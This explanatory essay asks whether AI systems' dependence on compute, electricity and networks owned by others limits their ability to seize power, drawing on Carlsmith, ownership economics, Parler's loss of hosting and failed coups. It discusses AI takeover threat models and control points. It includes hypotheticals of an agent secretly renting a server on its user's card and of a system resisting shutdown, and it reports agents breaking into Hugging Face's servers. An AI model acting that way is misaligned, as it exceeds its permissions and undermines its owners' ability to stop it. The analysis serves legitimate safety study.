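# AI systems as tenants on compute, power and networks owned by others

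## What an AI system runs on and who can withdraw it

An AI system is software and needs a machine to run it. The largest systems run on specialised chips, often more than a hundred thousand on one site, which draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and exchange data over commercial networks. Companies and governments own nearly all of this equipment. Some researchers worry that a capable enough AI system would try to take control from the people who built it. A common reply is that whoever owns the chips and the electricity can take them away, so the system would be acting against the people it needs in order to run. Most people who seized or kept political power in the past had land, troops or revenue, and on this view an AI system has nothing comparable.

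Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to its input. Anyone who has the file can copy it, but it does nothing until someone loads the weights onto chips and runs them. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once. The chips and the time on them are called compute. An agent is an instance that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and choosing each step based on the results so far.

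### The layers under one task

Suppose a factory manager asks an agent to find a replacement pump, compare prices from five suppliers and order the cheapest one that can arrive by Friday.

The agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs on the factory's own computer or a rented server. The program keeps a record of the task and sends it to the model, which returns a next step, such as opening a supplier's price list. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back. If someone stops the program, the order for the pump stops too, even though the model keeps serving other customers.

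When an AI agent orders supplies for a factory, its model runs in a data centre that may be a thousand miles away. The weights of a large model do not fit on one chip, so they are spread across the memory of a group of chips that compute each reply together. The data centre powers and cools the chips with electricity from a utility or an on-site generator, and fibre-optic cables carry requests in and replies out. The agent also needs permission from other companies. The suppliers' websites have to let it in, an email provider has to deliver the order confirmation, and a bank has to honour the factory's card.

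The table lists the usual owner of each layer and how quickly that layer can become unavailable. The speeds are order-of-magnitude estimates of what the equipment allows.

| Layer | Usual owner | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | The user or the developer | Whoever administers the machine; the developer, by refusing the program's requests | Seconds |
| Weights | The developer, unless it has published them | The developer, for the copies it holds | Minutes to hours; copies elsewhere stay where they are |
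| Chips | A cloud company, sometimes the developer | The cloud company | Seconds to minutes |
| Data centre | A cloud company or a specialist landlord | The operator; a court or regulator | Minutes for the operator; weeks or more for a court |
| Electricity | A utility, or generators on the site | The utility, often on the grid operator's instruction | Minutes, though batteries and generators may keep the site going |
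| Network | Telecoms carriers; the cloud company inside the building | Either of them | Minutes, longer where several carriers serve the site |
| Accounts and payments | Websites, email providers, banks | Each provider separately | Seconds per account |

Losing almost any single item in the table would stop this agent's pump order, but the items differ in how many other people their loss would affect. Cancelling the factory's card stops one purchase, while cutting power to the building stops every instance in it and every other customer's jobs running there. An owner who wants to stop one agent therefore has good reason to start near the top or bottom of the table, where withdrawing an item affects fewer people. How well any of these measures works against a system that resists being stopped is a separate question.

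### Developers who rent

An AI developer does not necessarily own what its models run on. Google comes close, since it designs chips and runs its own cloud business, but Anthropic relies on other companies. It trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and describes Amazon as its primary cloud provider. According to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), it has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036.

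In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the competing Grok models. The data centre has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and about 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic needed the capacity immediately, and a large new data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

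The terms of that lease show how a developer can lose its compute.

Under the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the two companies had enlarged the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares their filings, Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

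An operator can cut a customer off in minutes, but this one has promised to keep the service running for months. If it broke that promise, it would face a lawsuit, but the chips would be off in the meantime.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the company might need to take back the compute it leases to Anthropic if compute became very scarce, though he promises "a reasonable off-ramp" (The Standard, *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*). SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers. But a single customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. Withdrawing compute from that customer would sharply reduce SpaceX's revenue until another customer took the capacity.

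Anthropic's other contracts look more binding, at least on Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80 percent of it was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Those terms don't show how firmly the suppliers are committed to deliver.

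So the agent ordering the pump is a tenant, meaning that it can act only by using resources that others own and can withdraw, and its developer is a tenant too. The owners of those resources also depend on others. A data centre that generates its own power doesn't rely on the utility for it, but it still needs permits, and a court can shut its generators down. SpaceX powers Colossus 2, a second Memphis site, partly with gas turbines, and in July 2026 plaintiffs in a lawsuit asked a court to shut them down, alleging that SpaceX ran them without the required permits. The Chinese news site TMTPost predicted in *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* that a lower court would probably order a shutdown until the permits came through, though it might give SpaceX time to comply.

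### Cutting power in Texas

Texas law provides for disconnecting large electricity users in an emergency. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. According to Utility Dive's summary when Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill, data centres and other large, non-critical users must accept curtailment during "firm load shed", an emergency step in which supply cannot meet demand and utilities cut customers off to keep the whole grid from failing.

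The act's strictest provision covers customers who connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines. Before connecting such a customer, a utility must have a protocol for cutting the customer's load during a firm load shed and must install the equipment to do it. The utility must consult the customer as far as feasible, but the customer has no veto. The provision applies only to loads that connect after 31 December 2025, so data centres already on the grid by then are exempt, as are certain critical industrial users and natural gas facilities.

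Other provisions take effect earlier in an emergency and are less severe. They apply to new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's utility commission may lower. If such a site has backup generators that can carry at least half of its demand, ERCOT can have the utility order it either to switch to them or to reduce its load, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available on the market. An AI system at that site might keep running on diesel throughout the emergency. ERCOT must also set up a paid, voluntary scheme in which users of 75 megawatts or more agree to power down on at least 24 hours' notice. If a data centre sets up beside an existing power plant to draw from it directly, the commission can make reduced consumption during certain events a condition of approving the arrangement.

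The act does not address what software a data centre runs, so a utility could use it to switch off thousands of AI instances without knowing they existed, and no one gains authority under it to disconnect a data centre because an AI system inside is misbehaving. The act is good evidence that remote disconnection of very large computing sites is practical enough for a state to require it, but much weaker evidence that anyone would disconnect a site in time for a different purpose.

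### The argument from dependence

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he was at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) worked premise by premise through the worry that all this is supposed to answer. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 raised that to more than 10 percent.

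Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, anything that many kinds of agents with different aims would find useful in their environment. Power-seeking is the effort to gain or keep power, and he is concerned with cases that designers did not intend and that arise from problems with the system's objectives. A system need not value power for its own sake to seek it, since it might have an ordinary objective and correctly conclude that more power would help achieve it.

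Carlsmith's examples of what such a system might seek include more computing power, money, and staying on when people try to turn it off. He also lists abilities that give power to anyone highly skilled in them: scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. The table above already lists compute and money as belonging to other people, and a system can't use any of these abilities without compute.

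On his definition, a system has strategic awareness if it plans using a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power would lead to. As a loose test, he asks whether the system could answer two questions about as well as a person could: what would happen if it had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. It also has to use those answers when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, fails because it models only the game. Both questions are about the system's own supplies, so an AI system that passes will understand that it runs on resources that others own and can withdraw.

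That understanding is what the argument from dependence turns on. In four premises, it runs:

1. Human power-seekers succeeded with resources they controlled.
2. Everything an AI system does runs on resources that others own.
3. The owners can withdraw those resources quickly and at bearable cost.
4. An AI system that understands this has few workable ways to take power.

The conclusion is that human history is a poor guide to AI power-seeking.

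Premise 1 is a claim about history, and it works only if "controlled" means more than "used", since a general who borrows an army has used one. Premise 2 is about ownership, and premise 3 is about whether owners can exercise it in practice. Someone who thinks an owner could never afford to evict its largest customer could accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. Premise 4 is about the system's choices rather than its circumstances, and it depends on the system making plans and dropping any that would end with it being switched off.

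Coups, usurpations and palace intrigues are weak evidence about what an AI system would do or how far it would get, because the people involved did not run on compute, power and networks that others owned and could withdraw. This does not show that AI systems are safe or that they will not seek power, and someone who accepts every premise could still worry about AI for reasons unrelated to history.

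Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, holds a much stronger view. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, criticizes the idea of a machine with human-level ability in every area, which its subtitle calls "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". In an earlier essay for the Internet Governance Project, he wrote that AI applications run on machines that are "entirely dependent upon humans for their operation" and have an off switch.

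Mueller starts from the claim that machines have no values, because only living things can value anything. People set a machine's objectives, and greater intelligence does not change that. To act against its programming, a machine would have to become alive, in the sense of being able to reproduce and to preserve itself independently of human will. It would have to give up its "passive dependence" on energy, materials and code that humans supply. Mueller draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines to argue that physical autonomy is the hardest part, and he thinks programs are no closer to building the materials for their own existence than they were in 1950. He thinks cleverness does not help much with this, since rats and cockroaches survive and multiply very well without it. He would rather policymakers watch biotechnology laboratories than software developers.

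Mueller therefore does not need premise 4, because a system with no purposes of its own has no strategy to abandon. When an AI system does harm, he holds the people who built or deployed it responsible. In the four-premise argument, Carlsmith's planner does have objectives and understanding, but its dependence would hold it back anyway. A reader can reject Mueller's view of machine purposes and still agree with him about the off switch.

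## Tenant, owner, squatter and property

Mueller's off switch is useful only to someone with the right, or at least the ability, to press it, and that right normally comes with owning the machine. Economists have explained what ownership adds to a contract and why it puts an owner in a strong position over anyone who needs the asset.

### What an owner decides

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, and the contract doesn't mention one, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart use "specific rights" for control over the uses that a contract spells out and "residual rights" for control over all the others, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. On this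 view, ownership is never absolute. A lender may forbid the sale of a machine that secures a loan, and a government may take some rights by force, but the owner decides whatever is left.

Those leftover decisions can be worth a lot of money. Hart's published Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract doesn't specify ash content, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, since bringing coal from another mine might cost the plant even more. Economists call this hold-up. The plant could have avoided it by buying the mine in advance or by building at an equal distance from several mines.

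Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to a single right, the right to exclude others from using the asset. They illustrate it with a yacht, a chef, a skipper and a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that makes the service worth 240 to the tycoon, the only possible customer. The skipper is easy to replace, but there is no other yacht nearby. Nobody can write a long-term contract beforehand, so the parties bargain after the chef has paid for the training, and everyone whose agreement is necessary gets an equal share.

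If the skipper owns the yacht, all three have to agree and each gets 80. The chef would lose 20 by training, so doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, only the chef and the tycoon have to agree. Each gets 120, so the chef trains. The skipper is equally good at sailing in both cases, but owning the yacht raises the skipper's share of any deal from nothing to 80. A cloud company has the same kind of advantage over a developer that has nowhere else to run its models.

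An AI model does not fit the chef's role very well. The chef can leave the yacht and keep the skill, but a model's skill is in its weights, which usually belong to a developer. If a model did the cooking, the chef's 120 would go to the developer. Hart does allow that a worker who owns nothing can still be powerful. If the mine's manager is indispensable, the plant gains little by buying the mine, because she can demand a huge raise before changing the coal. An AI system that its owner could not replace might have some of that strength, though unlike the manager it can't resign.

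### Four positions

An ordinary tenant has a lease. The landlord has given up a specific right, such as the use of a flat for a year, and a court will enforce the lease even if the landlord finds someone willing to pay more. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX resemble a lease in this respect, since SpaceX has to give 90 days' notice before ending them.

A guest has permission to be on a property but no right to stay. Someone sleeping on a friend's sofa is a guest, and the friend can end the visit tonight without giving a reason.

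A squatter uses property without permission. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, is a squatter for as long as it uses them. The owner keeps every legal right but has to notice the squatter and remove it. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises the newer property-rights theories for implicitly assuming perfect enforcement of residual rights. In practice, enforcement costs money and other people can capture part of an asset's value.

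Property is a thing that someone owns. The owner decides where it is and what happens to it, and it has no legal say. Property can still act on its own, as some slave soldiers did when they overthrew their masters.

An AI system is usually both a guest and property. The developer owns the weights, and the administrator of the machine running an instance can end that instance without notice. If there is a lease, the developer holds it. SpaceX owes its 90 days' notice to Anthropic, and during that period Anthropic could stop any instance of Claude without owing that instance anything. So "tenant" accurately describes the system's dependence but overstates its rights.

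Ownership also affects how precisely someone can intervene. Hart and Moore observe that an employer can dismiss one worker, while a client who dislikes a contractor's worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Anthropic can stop one instance and leave the others running. A landlord that has let a whole data centre to Anthropic would normally have to act against Anthropic itself, because it has leased out the choice of what runs on the chips.

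An AI system would need legal personhood to hold a lease in its own name, and some US states have passed laws denying it to AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which argues that such laws are premature and too categorical. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

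Under a more detailed bill in Ohio, AI systems could not own property, bear liability or hold a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's (2025) summary for the state legislature, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026 (Ohio Legislature, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*).

### Parler and Amazon

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had legal personhood and a signed contract but still lost its hosting at short notice. It had accepted the customer agreement of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in June 2018. According to Amazon Web Services' *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), the company first alerted Parler in mid-November 2020 to posts that threatened violence, and sent more than 100 further examples over the next seven weeks. After the riot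 at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon told Parler on 9 January that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, and the site went offline that night.

Parler sued on 11 January. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach, and one clause did. But the next clause let Amazon terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend, which it had if it determined that Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny the breach. The judge found that Parler had not shown it was likely to win, and refused to make Amazon restore the service while the case continued (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). The court never made a final ruling on the contract. Parler dropped the case on 2 March (Competition Policy International, *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*) and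 filed a new one in state court the same day (The Hill, *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*).

Parler looked like a tenant until it broke a rule, and then its position was close to a guest's. This seems normal for hosting. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that every hosting agreement reserves the right to suspend a customer who violates the host's acceptable-use policy, and that the host can typically decide what counts as a violation. One of the blog's two commentators felt the outcome was unfair, given the 30-day clause. Goldman was less sympathetic and blamed Parler for relying on a single supplier for an essential service. He also suspected that Amazon's own internet providers impose similar terms on it.

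Parler's chief executive had predicted less than 12 hours of downtime, but the company later told the court that it faced "extinction". At least six other large hosts reportedly refused to take it on, and it was offline for five weeks. It came back on 15 February with SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles. NPR's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* (2021) described a very slow site that was closed to new users and did not seem to work on phones. Older posts were missing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021), even though Amazon had promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it.

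Parler still relied on other companies when its interim chief executive said the site no longer relied on "so-called 'Big Tech'". The New York Times (2021) reported that it used SkySilk's servers, the Russian firm DDoS-Guard to help it stay online and the Seattle firm Epik for its domain registration. In September 2022, Parler bought a cloud provider with about 50,000 square feet of data-centre space, according to Euronews (2022). The site was offline again from April 2023, and in December Fortune (2023) reported that it planned to relaunch on a private cloud.

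Parler's return is weak evidence that an AI system could also survive losing its host. Parler's executives, lawyers and money were never on Amazon's servers, and the company spent the five weeks looking for a new host while its software was idle. An AI system that runs in only one place has nobody of its own to do this, so its return would depend on its developer or on other people who wanted it back.

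### Renting a server on someone else's card

Suppose an agent does the bookkeeping for a small shop and can use a payment card in the shopkeeper's name. It rents a server for $50 a month and starts a program there. The hosting company has a valid card and a named customer, the shopkeeper, who can cancel the server or ask the bank to block the card. The agent can log in with a password, but that gives it no rights to the server.

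If the shopkeeper told the agent to rent servers as needed, the agent is a guest on a server that the shopkeeper leases. Otherwise it is squatting on the shopkeeper's account. The hosting company has no reason to complain because it is getting paid, and the shopkeeper, who does have a reason, may not know that the server exists. In that case the shopkeeper has formal control over the server but can't use it until someone reads the card statement.

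The agent might even earn enough with the server to cover the rent. That would not make it an owner, because Hart and Moore distinguish a claim to an asset's income from the right to control the asset, and the agent would legally have neither. It could use the money only as long as the shopkeeper did not intervene. A ban on AI systems owning property, like the one in Ohio's bill, would change this arrangement little, since the account already belongs to a person.

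### Models with public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, strangers can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer may attach a licence that forbids some uses, but enforcing it would mean finding the people who break it and suing them one by one. In practice, most of the residual control over each copy passes to whoever has the machine it runs on.

These strangers run the model willingly, so each instance is a guest and its host can stop it at any time, but nobody can stop every instance. If 10,000 people run the model and 9,999 delete it, the last one still has a working copy and can share it again. The second premise of the argument from dependence, that everything an AI system does runs on resources others own, remains true of every instance. The third premise, that owners can withdraw those resources quickly and with bearable losses, is still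 plausible for each host separately but not for all the hosts together.

This matters less if the instances have nothing to do with each other. One may be drafting emails and another helping with homework, and the model being hard to eradicate doesn't give either a plan to take power. The largest models also need a group of expensive chips to run, which limits how many strangers could host them.

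### Eviction, stopping and deletion

An AI system is like a human tenant in that it needs premises owned by someone else, and the owner can shut it out. But a person who loses a flat can still look for another one, borrow money or sue the landlord. An instance that loses its machine stops running, and it can't do anything about that unless someone starts it again.

Three events that are easy to confuse have different consequences for an AI system.

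| Event | What ends | What may remain | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Access to one host's machines | The weights, and instances on other machines | Another host, or the same one relenting |
| Stopping | A running instance | The weights, and a saved record of its work | Someone with the weights and enough compute |
| Deletion | A stored copy of the weights | Any other copies | Someone with another copy |

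If the data centre shuts down the chips that run the model for the agent ordering the factory's pump, that instance stops. The program on the factory's own computer still has the record of the task, so it can send the record to an instance elsewhere, and the order may go through a minute later. If the only record was on the machine that went down, a new instance has the same weights but has to compare the suppliers' prices again. If someone has also deleted every copy of the weights, no new instance can start.

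A host can evict a system and stop the instances on its own machines, but it usually can't delete the model, because the developer has copies elsewhere. Stopping the instances is enough for the argument from dependence while they stay stopped, since a stopped instance can't seize power. How long that lasts depends on who else has the weights and is willing to run them. Stopping one instance also doesn't stop the others, which can continue a shared plan if they have access to the record.

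## What human power-seekers controlled, and how far they depended on others

The argument from dependence starts from the claim that human power-seekers succeeded with resources they controlled. Grossman and Hart's account of ownership helps only a little in testing this claim, because the owner of a printing press can ask a court to enforce the right to decide what it prints, but someone seizing a country is usually breaking its laws and cannot rely on its courts. He controls land, soldiers and revenue only as far as other people cooperate, and theorists disagree about how much this limits him.

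### Holding land and taxing it

The best historical support for the premise comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). Tilly compared the states of early modern Europe to protection rackets, in which a gang charges people for protection from dangers that include the gang itself. He thought "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs" described the people who made wars and states more accurately than the main alternatives, at least for Europe in the past few centuries.

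A ruler who wanted to win wars needed money for soldiers. The soldiers could also disarm his rivals at home and enforce tax collection, and the taxes then paid for more soldiers. *The State as Organized Crime* (Labaree, 2021) stresses that these rulers built states without intending to. They wanted to fight well against dangerous neighbours, and central administration and steady revenue came out of that effort.

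In a later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly gave more weight to capital. Rulers in regions with few cities, such as Russia, took men and grain from the countryside by force, while those in regions with rich merchants, such as the Netherlands, bought or borrowed armed force and had to bargain with the people who had the money. So some of Tilly's successful state makers depended heavily on lenders.

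In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained why holding territory is more profitable than raiding it. He imagined roving bandits who steal whatever they find and move on, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A "stationary bandit" takes over one area, drives out the other thieves and steals regularly through taxes. Because he gets a share of everything the area produces, he gains by keeping the peace and providing other public goods that raise output.

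This works only if he expects to stay. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last ten years would collect 50 by taxing the farm and 100 by seizing it, so he seizes it. If he expects to last thirty years, taxing brings in 150 and he leaves the farmer alone. (This ignores interest.)

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that real dictators behave as Olson's argument predicts. He points out that the argument assumes something close to a profit-maximiser, and that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits too. This is a good objection to the idea that secure dictators govern well, but it does little to weaken premise 1, because Stalin and Mao certainly held territory and armies.

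A bigger problem for the premise is that Olson's bandit is one man. He can't guard a province or count its harvest alone, so he must rely on other people, who could stop working for him.

### Power that other people supply

Around 1550, as a student in France, Étienne de la Boétie asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1942 translation) why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". The tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, so his spies and soldiers must come from the people he oppresses. La Boétie argued that the people don't need to attack the tyrant, because he will fall if they stop supporting him.

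La Boétie allows for an exception. When a people loses a war and has to obey force, as Athens did under the Thirty Tyrants, he thinks its obedience is sad but not puzzling. A conqueror with a loyal army from elsewhere needs much less from his subjects than a home-grown tyrant does, though he still needs the army.

David Hume observes in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have more force than their governors, so government must rest on opinion. He applies this to the army as well. An emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". The opinions Hume means are that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property.

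Hume argues that a ruler needs authority before he can control many people through payment or fear. Nobody expects large rewards from a man with no authority, and one man's own strength can threaten only a few people. Any wider fear of him comes from what people think of him, or from "the presumed opinion of others". A tyrant could therefore survive even if everyone privately wanted him gone, as long as each person expected the rest to obey.

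The political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a theory of resistance. His *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who obey and help, their skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions, meaning punishments and other pressures. Only the last two look much like things a ruler could own, and sanctions still require police and soldiers willing to impose them.

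Sharp seems to go too far in concluding that power does not derive from violence. A farmer who hands over grain because a soldier is pointing a gun at him is cooperating in Sharp's sense, but the gun explains a good deal about why. Sharp's partial answer is that rulers need more than grudging compliance from the many people who help them, and that threats are a poor way of getting more. He also accepts that a ruler can often use a loyal part of the population to punish the rest.

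Sharp argues that refusal to obey a ruler works only if it is widespread and people keep it up under punishment. A united ruling minority can deal one by one with subjects who have no organisation of their own. Sharp therefore stresses the importance of bodies that can act independently of the ruler, such as unions, churches, towns and professional groups, which he calls "loci of power". A ruler who has destroyed them still depends on his subjects, but they have much more trouble using that dependence against him.

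### Which supporters matter

A ruler can lose the support of most people and stay in office, although these writers tend to speak of "the people". La Boétie saw this too, and writes later in his essay that four or five men keep the tyrant in power. Six favourites share in his plunder, six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand hold offices under the six hundred. Perhaps millions more get some small benefit.

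Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a modern and more exact version of this idea, called selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a simple two-party democracy, the selectorate is the voters and the winning coalition is about half of them. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

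A leader with a small winning coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards such as money and official posts. But a leader who needs millions of supporters can't give each of them much, so spending on policies that benefit everyone wins more support for the same money.

The theory also predicts that supporters will be more loyal when the leader needs a smaller share of the selectorate. Suppose the selectorate has 1,000 members and the leader needs only 6 of them. A supporter who helps a challenger take over may lose their place, because the new leader may prefer six other people. If every member is equally likely to be chosen, the supporter has a 0.6 percent chance of keeping a place. If the leader needed 501 supporters, the chance would be about 50 percent, and switching sides would be much less risky.

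On this reasoning, a ruler who depends on very few people can be safer than one who depends on many, because any of the other 994 people could take a disloyal supporter's place. An AI system that can run on only one company's chips is in a weaker position, because it has no replacement for its host and the host has no fear of losing its place. Rulers who relied on hired troops or a foreign government's money were sometimes in a similar position, with few supporters and no easy way to replace them.

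### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch is a well-documented case of people who seized a capital and claimed the chancellorship but could not govern. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, so the government ordered the Ehrhardt Naval Brigade, a paramilitary unit of 5,000 to 6,000 men, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz instead sent the brigade to occupy Berlin. On 13 March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, who ran an agricultural credit bank in East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

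The army did not defend the government against the Kapp Putsch in 1920. Arnold Brecht, a senior official at the Chancellery, recalls in his memoirs (*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, 1966) that the defence minister asked his generals to fight and all but one advised against it, arguing that "The German army does not shoot at the German army." The president and most of the ministers left for Dresden and then Stuttgart.

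On his way out, the government's press chief gave Brecht a call for a general strike to pass to the newspapers, which he did. Brecht then had all the Chancellery's official metal stamps brought to him and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how unconvincing the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp. When a man with two armed soldiers asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp, Brecht said that he had sworn an oath to the constitution and knew only Chancellor Bauer, and he left with the stamps still in his pocket.

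Sharp and Jenkins report in *The Anti-Coup* that qualified candidates turned down ministerial posts and that the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to give the plotters money. Bank officials would not honour a cheque without signatures from the proper authorities. The strike spread from Berlin to the rest of the country and involved up to 12 million workers. German History in Documents and Images, a website of historical sources, records that by 15 March the capital had no electricity, gas or running water. Military units in Berlin had to communicate by courier. On 17 March the Berlin Security Police demanded that Kapp resign, and he did.

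Sharp and Jenkins distinguish physical control of a building from political control of what goes on in it. Troops can occupy a railway yard, but they can't run the railway if its workers and managers won't operate the trains. The plotters held the ministries but didn't have the people needed to run them.

It is less clear how much of the failure was due to refusal. Brecht gives equal credit to the shallowness of the plot, the resistance of the working classes and the loyalty of most top ministry officials. He was an official himself and might be expected to think well of his colleagues. Other accounts describe much of the senior bureaucracy as sympathetic to the coup and waiting to see who would win, and officials in the eastern provinces did obey Kapp. Politicians in Berlin also helped end the coup by offering new elections and an amnesty if the leaders stepped down. Better plotters, with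 a cabinet ready and some money, might have lasted longer.

Brecht also compares 1920 with events twelve years later, when officials obeyed the governments of Papen and then Hitler. Those governments needed the ministries as much as Kapp had, but the president had appointed both chancellors, whereas Kapp had acted against the president. In 1920 an official who refused to obey Kapp could say that he was following orders, and he knew from the strike call that others would refuse too.

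Coups succeed too often for Kapp's failure to support a general rule. Sharp and Jenkins describe three failed coups, in Germany in 1920, France in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991. They also give a longer list of successful ones, including Ghana in 1966, Libya in 1969 and Chile in 1973, and accept that similar resistance has failed elsewhere. They think many populations that gave in opposed the coup but did not know what to do. The successful usurpers depended on other people, as Kapp did, but they got the obedience they needed.

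### Six hundred of a thousand officers

A simple model shows how a ruler can depend completely on others and still be safe. Suppose he has 1,000 officers and needs 600 of them to carry out his orders. If more than 400 refuse, he falls; otherwise, he stays in power and punishes those who refused.

Suppose an officer who refuses an order gains 2 if the ruler falls, perhaps through promotion under the next government, and loses 18 if the ruler survives. An officer who obeys gets 0 either way. If *p* is the chance that the ruler falls, refusing is worthwhile only when 2*p* is greater than 18(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 90 percent. One officer's choice barely changes *p*, so each would have to be very confident that hundreds of others will refuse too, and all 1,000 might detest the ruler and still obey him for years.

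In the same model, obedience can collapse suddenly. If everyone becomes confident that the others will refuse, refusing becomes the safe choice. A public call to strike can have this effect even if it contains no new information about the ruler, because everyone who reads it knows that the others have read it too.

By contrast, when an AI system has a single host, that host can stop it with one decision and doesn't have to wonder whether 400 others will join in. The table compares several arrangements, assuming that each person or company is equally likely to refuse and that they decide independently unless noted.

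| Who supplies the support | What ends it | Chance it ends if each refuses with probability 30% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 officers | More than 400 refuse | Almost zero | Almost certain |
| 1,000 officers who all follow one signal | They refuse together | 30% | 50% |
| One host | It refuses | 30% | 50% |
| Five hosts, any one of which is enough | All five refuse | 0.2% | 3% |
| Five suppliers, all of them necessary | Any one refuses | 83% | 97% |

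If officers decide independently, a small rise in each one's chance of refusing can greatly increase the ruler's risk of falling near the threshold. When each officer has a 35 percent chance of refusing, the ruler has well under a 1 percent chance of falling. When each has a 45 percent chance, the ruler's risk is more than 99 percent. These figures are only illustrative because real officers watch each other, but they suggest why a government that looks solid can fall within a week.

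To a ruler, officers who can coordinate perfectly are the same as a single host. That is why Sharp cares so much about unions and other independent bodies, and why tyrants try to break them up. Premise 1 therefore needs rewording. Others could withdraw the resources that human power-seekers controlled, but many power-seekers depended on a large number of people who found it hard and dangerous to withdraw support at the same time. An AI system that relies on one owner lacks that protection.

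The difference is one of degree, since human plots can also depend on a few people. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where their opponents had gathered. They needed an elite KGB unit, the Alpha Group, to lead the assault. The heads of the paratroops and the air force refused to take part, and hours before the planned assault, Alpha's commander said his men would not take part either. The plotters depended on a handful of commanders for this task, even though they appeared to have the whole Soviet military behind them.

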